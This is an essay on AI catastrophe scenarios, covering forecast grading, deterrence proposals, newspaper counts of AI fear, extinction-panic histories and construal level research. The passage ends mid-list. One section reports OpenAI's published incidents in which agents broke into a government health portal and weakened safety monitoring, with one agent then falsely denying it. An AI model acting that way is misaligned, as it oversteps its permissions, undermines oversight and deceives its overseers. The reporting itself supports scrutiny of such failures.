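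At first there was little evidence for the worry that AI could help people carry out biological attacks. In an experiment that the RAND Corporation published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. The chatbot made no significant difference to how workable their plans were. In April 2025, however, researchers at SecureBio and other organisations reported that an OpenAI model had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. The test shows that AI now has some of the specialist knowledge that novices lack, but it doesn't show that a novice could succeed, because answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work.

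### The return of deterrence

Older ideas also came back as remedies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares the politics of AI to nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks directs the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. They argue that a state would regard a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a mortal threat, because the rival might dominate the world or lose control of its machine. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none should try. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

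A weakness of the comparison is that under mutual assured destruction a country retaliates after an attack it can hardly fail to notice, whereas here it would have to strike first, at a project inside a rival's computers, based on a guess about how close that project was to success. *AI 2027*, published a month later, contains a version of this problem. After China steals an American model, the US president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its main site from the internet. Both countries then move forces closer to Taiwan.

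Arms control is another Cold War model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, and would track AI chips to make sure everyone complied. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, offers a plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly under a "verified slowdown".

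Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the basic proposal in *AI 2040* "an old and simple idea" and credits *AI 2040* with trying to work out how to carry it out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan avoids the hardest part. It gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing but probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Friedman argues, Beijing would see it as containment.

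These borrowings concern the remedy, which is part of the setting. They don't explain why an AI would escape control or help someone start a pandemic, so rejecting the nuclear comparison does not answer either threat model. But the remedies do assume that two powers lead in AI. A treaty lasting from 2026 to 2040 would have to survive at least three American presidential elections and any change in which countries lead.

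### Checking scenarios against real systems

Wiener had to reason from a checkers program, but since 2022 writers have been able to study systems much closer to the ones they worry about. A recent scenario may therefore follow the news because the news contains evidence. Such a scenario is more useful if it includes predictions that others can check.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on a standard programming test by mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, well below the forecast of 85 per cent. The length of the programming tasks that AI could complete had grown slightly faster than in a typical run of the AI 2027 forecasting model, but at only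 two-thirds of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

By August 2026 the estimated speed had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent. The authors said their biggest mistake was their prediction about public attention, because a survey did not show the growth in concern about AI that they had expected. They were assessing their own predictions, though anyone can check the revenue and the test scores. The scenario was clearly wrong about public attention and the Chinese government's plans, both of which depend on how people respond to AI.

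Forecasts of slow progress have failed as well. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. In "The Plateau", a shortage of data holds AI back by 2026 and models still struggle with basic reasoning, which did not happen.

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions since it was published. Kokotajlo first moved his median estimate for when an AI will match top human experts at almost everything from 2028 to 2030. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made several dates earlier because AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. One was the date when a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

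A simple calculation from the August update shows how much these dates depend on one uncertain measurement. It starts with the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, where 2 means that they work twice as fast. Kokotajlo put the current figure at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and expected AI to replace human programmers once the figure reached 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19:

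- Number of doublings: log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2
- Time needed: 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, which gives spring 2028

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it believed its method underestimated the figure. Anthropic employees asked in April 2026 reported a speed-up of about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 makes the date about a year later. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that two other methods gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his.

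A larger revision followed in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to its own progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the fastest of their models had implied less than a 4 per cent chance of this. They now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and saw a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI could do all office work before 2028.

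*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that others revised their dates too. Christiano, who in 2019 had described a slow loss of control, now thought that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Many people remained sceptical. The main reason given for each 2026 revision to the *AI 2027* dates was a measurement. This fits the evidence explanation better than the projection one. But the evidence comes largely from a few companies and their staff, and the November revision relies heavily on a single report.

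On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed attempt, without human help. In April a model had beaten a smaller, weakly defended network for the first time. A real attack on a well-guarded company would be harder, because the December test had no active defenders, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a set-up mistake gave them some extra access. Still, *AI 2027* describes an AI that comes close to the best human hackers in February 2027, and that no longer looks far-fetched.

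Whether AI systems would use such abilities against their owners is a separate question. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, misbehaved. In one case, an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data. In two others, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

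An agent that weakens monitoring to finish a task resembles the AI that locked out the inspectors in the grain scenario. These cases support the idea that a system can work against oversight without being told to. They are much weaker evidence for the lasting, hidden goals of the AI in *AI 2027*. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often agents do this.

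### Measurements and political assumptions

| Element | What supports it | What it assumes about politics |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress, with AI speeding up AI research | Test scores, revenue, METR's estimate and staff surveys | No government or company deliberately slows it down |
| AI that can break into networks | Tests on simulated networks | Little |
| AI that works against oversight | Recorded incidents, of unknown frequency | Little |
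| AI with lasting goals of its own | Mostly arguments about how training works | Little |
| AI that helps to start a pandemic | Tests of knowledge, but not of a whole attack | Little |
| A race that rules out a pause | The measured gap between American and Chinese models | The two governments continue to distrust each other |
| Gradual loss of influence | The spread of AI into jobs and institutions | The public does not resist, or resists and fails |
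| A small group that seizes power | Past coups, and the small number of leading AI companies | AI remains in few hands, with weak outside checks |

The political assumptions are mostly about whether people would notice a danger in time and act together to stop it. The rivalry with China is the clearest example. Tests can show how far apart American and Chinese models are, but not whether the two governments would agree to a pause if both were frightened enough.

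Since August 2026, *AI 2027* has stated explicitly that its dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. In a single post, Lifland and colleagues both predict superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and call for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies agreed to one, the forecast would no longer apply, even if every measurement behind it was correct.

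## What newspaper counts and histories of extinction fear show

*AI 2027* misjudged public attention, which is hard to forecast but fairly easy to measure afterwards, because newspapers leave a searchable record. Several groups of researchers have counted what that record contains. Their counts also show what each period worried about, and because they weren't compiled to fit a particular scenario, they help guard against choosing worries in hindsight to match one.

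### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched more than 3 million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016. They kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. Three paid workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was really about AI, rated its outlook from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list it expressed. The list included the concern that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

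Newspaper coverage of AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worry about jobs also grew, while complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988 and then declined.

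The result about control rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern as present if just one of the three workers ticked it. When they tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, 81 per cent of the labels were correct. Requiring two workers to tick it removed the errors but lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases. If the error rate was similar for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions were mistakes. The rise is probably real, since a program trained on the same labels found a similar one in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. But Reddit users also read the news, and the size of the rise is much less certain.

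Fast and Horvitz also worked out which of the newspaper's subject keywords were most closely associated with AI articles in each period. Some of them were:

| Period | Keywords associated with AI |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | Space weapons, speech, automation |
| 1990–1994 | Volcanoes, satellites, science fiction |
| 1995–1999 | Chess, Mars, computer games |
| 2000–2004 | Drones, nanotechnology, vacuum cleaners |
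| 2005–2009 | Search engines, GPS, voice recognition systems |
| 2010–2015 | Driverless vehicles, doomsday, empathy |

Most of these keywords name technologies that were in the news, and few name fears. "Space weapons", for example, reflects stories about President Reagan's missile shield, including one suggesting that the same kind of fast computing might both produce AI and run the shield. A keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify, so the presence of "doomsday" on the list is not evidence of widespread dread. The list still supports the weak form of the claim about AI scenarios, because the subjects journalists connected with AI changed every few years.

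The strong form is harder to support, because several scenarios appeared before the public excitement about AI that is supposed to have produced them. Vinge gave his talk on the Singularity in 1993, when press interest in AI was close to its lowest point. Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003 and Yudkowsky drafted his chapter in 2006, also before coverage took off.

In at least one case, experts influenced the press. Eric Horvitz, who later helped to count the fears expressed in the newspaper, had co-chaired a panel of AI researchers that met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the long-term future of their field. The newspaper ran a front-page story about the meeting in 2009, and Fast and Horvitz mention it as one of the events that preceded the rise in coverage. An article from that year described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss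 of human control. Some of the fear in the newspaper was therefore a report of what experts had said.

For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts. Only 40 of these mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. The "robots" were mostly guided missiles in the 1950s and mostly spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The first abstract expressing concern that people would lose their jobs to AI dates from the early 1980s. But the search missed the automation scare of the early 1960s, because people then wrote about "automation" and "cybernation". Counting words can therefore date the start of a fear some twenty years too late.

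### Four kinds of apocalypse

A second count tracked the fear rather than the technology. Two scholars writing in The Conversation collected every article in *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to 2023 that contained the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". After they removed articles about religion and entertainment, they had 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

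Nuclear war appeared in more of these articles than any other threat until the end of the Cold War. Climate and disease each overtook it in the 1990s, and climate pulled well ahead in the 2000s and 2010s. COVID-19 then caused a spike in articles about disease, with almost three times as many in the first four years of the 2020s as in the whole of the 2010s. AI was almost absent until 2015, but in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time.

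This makes it possible to test AI scenarios against a worry that wasn't picked to fit them. If each decade's biggest fear shaped its AI scenarios, those of the 2000s and 2010s should be full of climate change. Yudkowsky's AI that uses nanotechnology, Bostrom's paperclip machine and Christiano's institutions that pursue the wrong measure show no obvious influence from it. A determined critic could read the paperclip story as a parable about using up the Earth's resources, and Critch and Russell's "Production Web", whose firms use up natural resources, is a closer match. These few scenarios are not a systematic sample, but climate change had such a long lead in the press that a strong influence should have been easier to find.

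The count has some weaknesses. Its compilers chose the four fears in advance, so terrorism could not appear on the list however often journalists called it apocalyptic. An article that mocks talk of an apocalypse counts as much as one that predicts an apocalypse. The article in The Conversation also treats the press as a measure of public concern, based on research by the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka. They found that the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it, but their research was mostly about government policy.

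Attention may also follow a real hazard. Newspapers wrote more about apocalyptic disease after 2020 because a pandemic was killing millions of people, and it would be strange to call that a projection. At other times attention changes even though the hazard has not. For *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon (2026) searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026. About 10 per cent of stories mentioned AI and about 2 per cent mentioned climate change, although Europe was in a heatwave when he repeated the search. If the two subjects were unrelated, about 0.2 per cent of stories would mention both. Only 0.05 per cent did, so journalists seem to keep them apart.

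### After ChatGPT

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared coverage from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly number of articles rose from 132 to 842. They then used software to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk.

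The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Part of this increase occurred because articles mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average instead of 8.8, which gave each article more chances to contain a danger-related sentence. In a check that avoids this problem, two people each read 200 danger-related sentences from before the launch and 200 from after it. Both found that the share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds.

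Much of the change came from coverage of fraud, cheating and other misuse of the new tools, though vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled. Language about warnings became up to three times as common. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused any of this. The second six-month period they studied includes the open letter of March 2023, so journalists were partly reporting warnings that experts had just issued.

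Extinction gets a small part of the news coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to sort the harms into categories. Harms to society, such as job losses and election manipulation, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, and existential risks in 7.24 per cent. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release, while those about long-term risks increased less. Most of the Swedish articles had no central argument about risk.

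Coverage also depends on who is writing. Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8 per cent from left-leaning ones. Their language model made many mistakes, so a gap this small deserves little weight. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports significant differences between countries for every category of AI risk except privacy and security. Journalists in these countries were writing about many of the same AI systems, so at least some of the differences probably reflect what editors and readers care about, which fits the selection explanation.

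A similar shift towards present-day misuse took place among people who had worried about extinction for years. Researchers studied LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, and compared 884 posts about AI risk from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. After reading a sample, they divided the risks into two kinds. Abstract risks come from a future AI's own goals, as in the paperclip story, while tangible risks come from people misusing existing systems, for example to write malware or build a bomb. They then wrote 32 model sentences for each kind, and a program measured which set each post resembled more closely. On 40 test posts, the program agreed with the joint verdict of three human readers 85 per cent of the time.

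The share of posts that leaned towards tangible risks rose from 28.5 to 39.5 per cent. In a more cautious analysis, which left out posts that the program could not place with confidence, the average post moved towards tangible risks by 0.41 standard deviations. A smaller shift, of 0.29 standard deviations, followed the release of the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into two camps.

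The method may exaggerate the change. One of the example sentences for tangible risk was about tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content, so a later post could count as tangible partly because it named ChatGPT, which no post could have done before the product existed. Even with this bias, about 60 per cent of the later posts were closer to the abstract kind. The older worry about an AI's own goals had not depended on ChatGPT, and it persisted when there was something more concrete to discuss.

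Counts of this kind are little help in explaining why anyone finds an argument convincing. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) tried to learn more about the reasons by analysing 371,312 newspaper articles and nearly 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and by interviewing AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They identified three main disputes: how to build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

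Even these interviews do not show whether experts' threat models are sound. The participants were mostly managers, data scientists, researchers and engineers whom Anthis had found through LinkedIn events, and few people in such jobs work on catastrophic risk. A reader has to examine the steps of a threat model to judge it. A more direct way to test whether scenarios reflect their decade would be to ask readers to guess when each one was written, without telling them the date.

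### Three accounts of extinction fear

Most digital archives are too recent to show how the fear of human extinction began. Three essayists have looked further back, and each gives a different reason why the fear spreads.

In Salon's *We're all gonna die!*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres argues that fear of human extinction grows in sudden steps, usually after scientists discover a new way for humanity to die. In the 1850s the second law of thermodynamics implied that the Sun would eventually burn out. Hydrogen bombs followed a century later. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and the discovery of a huge crater in Mexico about ten years later convinced most doubters. People had imagined deadly comets and plagues long before, but few took them seriously without evidence. Torres also partly credits the decline of Christianity, which had taught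 that humanity could not simply die out.

Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, describes fear of extinction as coming in waves rather than steps. In this account, rapid changes in science, technology and world politics set off short "extinction panics", which fade as people get used to the changes. One such panic came in the 1920s, after a pandemic and a world war, and already included a fear of machines. When Čapek's play about murderous robots opened in Tokyo in 1923, the biology professor Makoto Nishimura was so alarmed that he set out to build benevolent robots to prevent the outcome it depicted.

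Harper considers these elite panics, in which powerful people turn anxiety about their own privileges into predictions about the whole species. His examples don't fit this very well, because they include the socialists H. G. Wells and J. B. S. Haldane, a biologist, as well as Winston Churchill, who was moving to the right at the time. Harper thinks some panics came from bad science but that the nuclear fears of the Cold War had a real basis, and he doesn't use the history to dismiss current fears.

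Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium that since the First World War there has been a constant demand for stories in which technology destroys civilisation. In the 1860s intellectuals had worried that coal would run out and industrial society would end with it, but the public took almost no notice. Since 1918, he thinks, each popular apocalypse has gone through much the same stages:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough.
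2. Some of them explain how this could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and leave out the caveats.
4. After 20 or 30 years without a disaster, most people lose interest.

If demand for stories about doom were constant, a new fear should take attention away from an old one. Simon's figures for AI and climate change are consistent with that. The surge of articles about apocalyptic disease in 2020 is not good evidence for it, because COVID-19 alone explains the surge.

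### When nuclear war came to mean extinction

Nuclear war is a good test of these accounts because the dates of the weapons are certain. Torres (2023), in *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, argues that the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 made people fear for civilisation but not for the species. That changed in 1954. The United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb in late 1952, and on 1 March 1954 it exploded another, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded about 15. Radioactive coral fell on roughly 7,000 square miles of ocean and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Instruments detected traces as far away as Europe, and scientists realised that fallout from a war might reach everyone.

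The best evidence for this account is the change in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's warnings between 1945 and 1954. In August 1945 he wrote that unless people acquired some common sense, "we shall all perish", but the worst case he described was a return to the Dark Ages, with the cities gone and small farming communities left. In a BBC broadcast in December 1954, he warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might bring "universal death", and cited the Bikini test as the reason. A keyword count would have classed both texts as fear of extinction, and only reading them shows that people survive in the worst case he described in 1945.

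Evidence explains Russell's fear better than projection does. His temperament and politics had changed much less than the facts had. The general mood doesn't explain the timing very well either, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War had ended the year before Castle Bravo.

But people had written about human self-extermination long before 1954:

| Date | Writer | Expected cause | Expected result |
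|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | Churchill | New weapons of war | Humanity can exterminate itself |
| 1925 | Haldane | Energy from inside the atom, if anyone could use it | "Complete and peremptory annihilation" |
| 1945 | Russell | Atomic bombs | Cities destroyed, farming villages survive |
| 1950 | Leo Szilard, physicist | "Cobalt bombs" designed to spread long-lasting fallout | The whole Earth irradiated |
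| 1954 | Russell | Fallout from hydrogen bombs | "Universal death" |

The first two entries come from Harper's essay and the fourth from Palladium. They contradict Torres, who calls 1954 the first time people saw human self-annihilation as a real possibility. Churchill wrote thirty years earlier that humanity already had the tools to exterminate itself, and Szilard described death by fallout four years before Castle Bravo. Landau-Taylor writes that Szilard's idea caused widespread fear, but gives no evidence that the fear was widespread before 1954.

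Torres is therefore right about when the fear spread but wrong about when it began. Churchill and Haldane had the idea before any weapon could carry it out. Castle Bravo gave scientists a mechanism they could measure, and the fear then reached Russell's radio audience of several million. AI takeover likewise alarmed the wider public only long after Butler and Turing had described it.

The later history supports Harper's argument better. Fear of nuclear extinction receded somewhat in the 1960s, although the weapons remained. It peaked in the 1980s after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the election of Ronald Reagan and new research on nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and causes famine. Of these, only the nuclear winter research was a scientific development. Discoveries seem to start such fears, but politics seems to have more influence on how strongly people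 feel them from year to year.

Landau-Taylor's timetable, which gives each apocalypse a lifespan of 20 or 30 years, fits poorly with the count in The Conversation. Nuclear war was still the leading apocalypse in that count at the end of the Cold War, more than 40 years after Hiroshima. He can keep to his timetable only by treating blast, fallout and nuclear winter as separate, successive apocalypses, and almost any history could be made to fit if fears can be divided that freely.

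His explanation of why the fear of nuclear winter faded is more useful. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as the models had predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared from the upper atmosphere faster than expected. He thinks these results counted against the theory, but that the public lost interest mostly because the Cold War ended and the media moved on. If so, the public's loss of interest had little to do with the evidence and was no better a guide to the danger than its earlier alarm.

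Torres argues that Russell was right to worry about nuclear extinction given the science of the time, but that the danger turned out to be exaggerated, since recent studies suggest that even an all-out nuclear war would leave survivors. Torres guesses that warnings about AI are exaggerated too, because it is very hard to kill people everywhere from Siberia to the Amazon rainforest. This is a fair challenge to any scenario in which everybody dies, but it carries less weight against the threat models behind those scenarios. Unlike fallout, an AI that treated survivors as an obstacle could search for them. And, as Lifland pointed out, humanity could lose control to an AI without dying out.

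## What construal level research says about imagining the distant future

Construal level theory, which comes from psychology, might explain why someone describing the year 2060 would fill it with the worries of the present. Histories and newspaper counts can't explain this, though they can show when a fear spread. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out the theory in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). People directly experience only themselves, here and now, and have to construct everything else in their minds. The theory holds that the further something is from that starting point, the more abstractly people think about it.

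An event can be psychologically distant in four ways: it can be far off in time, be far away in space, happen to people unlike oneself, or be unlikely. For a reader who considers it improbable, an AI catastrophe in 2060 is distant in both time and likelihood.

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) explains construal level theory with the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

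Abstract thinking is useful because general ideas hold in more situations than details do. In *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015) give the example that people in almost any time or place can "play some music", but they can "play a CD" only where CDs exist.

The standard measure of abstract thinking is the Behavior Identification Form, which lists 25 everyday activities and offers a concrete and an abstract description of each. Locking a door, for example, is either "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. The form dates from 1989, and some of its concrete descriptions are outdated. For paying the rent, the choice is between "writing a check" and "maintaining a place to live", and only the abstract description still applies to the many tenants who no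 longer write cheques.

### Two opposite predictions

The rent example suggests that the further ahead authors look, the fewer details of their own decade their scenarios should contain. Someone thinking abstractly about 2080 might keep the failure mechanism of the grain scenario, a machine that pursues a badly stated goal, and leave out the port authority and the UN inspectorate.

The theory can just as easily support the opposite prediction. A story needs specific characters, actions and places, so an author with only an abstract idea of 2080 has gaps to fill, and familiar images are the easiest material to use. *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, 2002) reports experiments in which people sorted objects into broader categories for situations in the distant future. People also expected good and bad experiences in the distant future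 to be more typical of their kind, less varied and more extreme, and for someone writing in 1960 the typical catastrophe was a nuclear war.

Values could also fill the gaps. They are abstract, so according to the theory they should influence people's judgements more when the events are distant. An author might then build a scenario around whatever their society most admires or fears, and a catastrophe set in 2080 would reflect the author's decade more than a catastrophe set next year would.

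Construal level theory can explain both a sparse scenario and one full of period detail, so neither is evidence for it. But the two predictions concern different quantities. If details fade with distance, scenarios set further in the future should contain fewer named weapons, countries and technologies. If familiar material fills the gaps, a larger share of those details should come from the author's own decade. Both could happen at once, because even a short list of details can come entirely from that decade.

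Robin Hanson, the economist who debated AI with Yudkowsky in 2008, used construal level theory to explain why people talk so unreliably about the future. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a blog post from November of that year, he drew on the theory's contrast between "near" and "far" thinking. In far thinking, people make confident predictions and extreme judgements of good and bad. He argued in later posts that speakers suffer little for being wrong about distant matters, so they can use these topics to show off their ideals instead of working out what will happen.

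If Hanson is right, a scenario set in 2080 is better evidence of its author's values than of what 2080 will be like. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on construal level theory, though, because people could moralise about the future without personal consequences even if they pictured it in concrete detail.

The evidence that values matter more at a distance in time is weak. In 2008 Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were distant. Four years later Gong and Medin concluded the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić then reported four larger experiments in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, and found no systematic effect of time. In their reply, *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances* (2014), Eyal,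 Liberman and Trope themselves referred to a lack of consistent effects of time on moral judgement.

### From 32 people to 11,775

Both predictions assume that distance makes people think more abstractly. Liberman and Trope first tested this in 1998. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 activities from the form, either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between the descriptions of each. Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions. The effect size d, the difference between the two group averages measured in standard deviations, was 0.92.

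That is a large effect, but with so few people the plausible range ran from 0.18 to 1.66. Effects found in small experiments also tend to be overestimates. With 32 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about 0.72 to be statistically significant, so any significant effect will look large. If journals mostly print significant results, the published effects will be too large even when every researcher is honest.

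A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of all four kinds of distance and found an average effect of 0.475. The effect was no larger in studies by researchers from Trope's and Liberman's laboratories than in studies by others. It was also about the same for measures of abstract thinking as for measures of concrete thinking, which suggests that distance both adds generalities and removes details.

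Soderberg and colleagues also looked for signs that studies with weak results were missing. A standard correction estimated that 39 were missing and reduced the effect to 0.299. They kept the higher, uncorrected figure as their best estimate, arguing that imprecise measures make effects look smaller and would partly offset the bias from missing studies. This was a guess, because they could not tell which error was larger.

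Later checks suggested that the missing studies were the bigger problem. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a post on a blog about the credibility of psychological research, analysed 3,970 test results from 200 articles. It estimated that only about 14 per cent of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant, and that up to 31 per cent of the published significant results might be false positives.

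In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the 2015 meta-analysis with a newer correction for missing studies. Calderon and colleagues report that the corrected effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. The method averages over several statistical models, some of which assume no effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that this can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero. The reanalysis therefore gives good reason to distrust the figure of 0.475, but it is weak evidence that the true effect is zero.

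New experiments avoid this problem if researchers commit to a plan beforehand and publish whatever they find. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood did this with 485 students at the University of California, Davis, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*. The students chose the right date on a calendar, spent a minute imagining their lives either one day or one year ahead, and then filled in the form. Those who imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day, an effect of 0.28. Ledgerwood had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, which she and her co-authors now thought had probably overestimated the effect. They listed an unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 people, larger than any published one they knew of, in which the effect went in the opposite direction.

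The largest test appeared in its final form in 2026. Calderon and colleagues collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions and ran a separate experiment for each kind of distance. They had first tried out five measures by simply telling people to think in abstract or concrete terms. Only the Behavior Identification Form responded as it should, so they used it throughout. The results were:

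- **Time** (tomorrow or next year): 0.08
- **Space** (a flat nearby or in a distant city): 0.04
- **Likelihood** (a 95 or 5 per cent chance that a friend will move house): 0.03
- **Social distance** (a similar or a dissimilar person): −0.27

Only the result for time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was barely distinguishable. On average, people who imagined next year chose about 0.3 more abstract descriptions, out of 19, than people who imagined tomorrow.

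The result for social distance seemed to contradict the theory, which predicts that people describe the actions of someone unlike them more abstractly. A British woman of 24, for instance, would imagine either Hannah, aged 26, who shared her interests, or Paul, aged 44, who did not. People described the actions of someone like Hannah more abstractly. This happened because the form's abstract descriptions tend to be more pleasant than its concrete ones, a flaw a reviewer had pointed out before the experiment began. For greeting someone, for example, the concrete description is "saying hello" and the abstract one is "showing friendliness". People were being kinder to the person who resembled them, and once Calderon and colleagues allowed for pleasantness, the effect shrank to 0.006.

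Suppose one randomly chosen person imagines a distant time and another imagines a near one. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect size d can be converted into the chance that the first person thinks more abstractly than the second. With no effect, that chance is 50 per cent.

| Study | Data | d | Chance that the person imagining the more distant case thinks more abstractly |
|---|---|---|---|
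| Liberman and Trope, 1998 (time) | 32 people | 0.92 | 74% |
| Soderberg and colleagues (all distances) | 125 studies | 0.475 | 63% |
| The same, with their own correction | 125 studies | 0.30 | 58% |
| Sánchez and colleagues (time) | 485 people | 0.28 | 58% |
| Calderon and colleagues (time) | 2,941 people | 0.08 | 52% |
| The same, allowing for pleasantness | 2,941 people | 0.12 | 53% |

A separate project checked whether the problem went beyond this one form. Researchers picked 20 published studies of the theory at random, so that they could not be accused of choosing ones likely to fail. They repeated the studies with samples two and a half times as large, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, according to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a summary from the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The average effect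 was equivalent to a d of less than about 0.2.

### What the theory's defenders reply

A commentary in the journal that published the 2026 experiments, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blames the way Calderon and colleagues carried them out. It objects that:

- many participants were not paying attention;
- some were not native speakers of the language they read, and some translations changed the meaning;
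- the descriptions of near and distant events were confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness;
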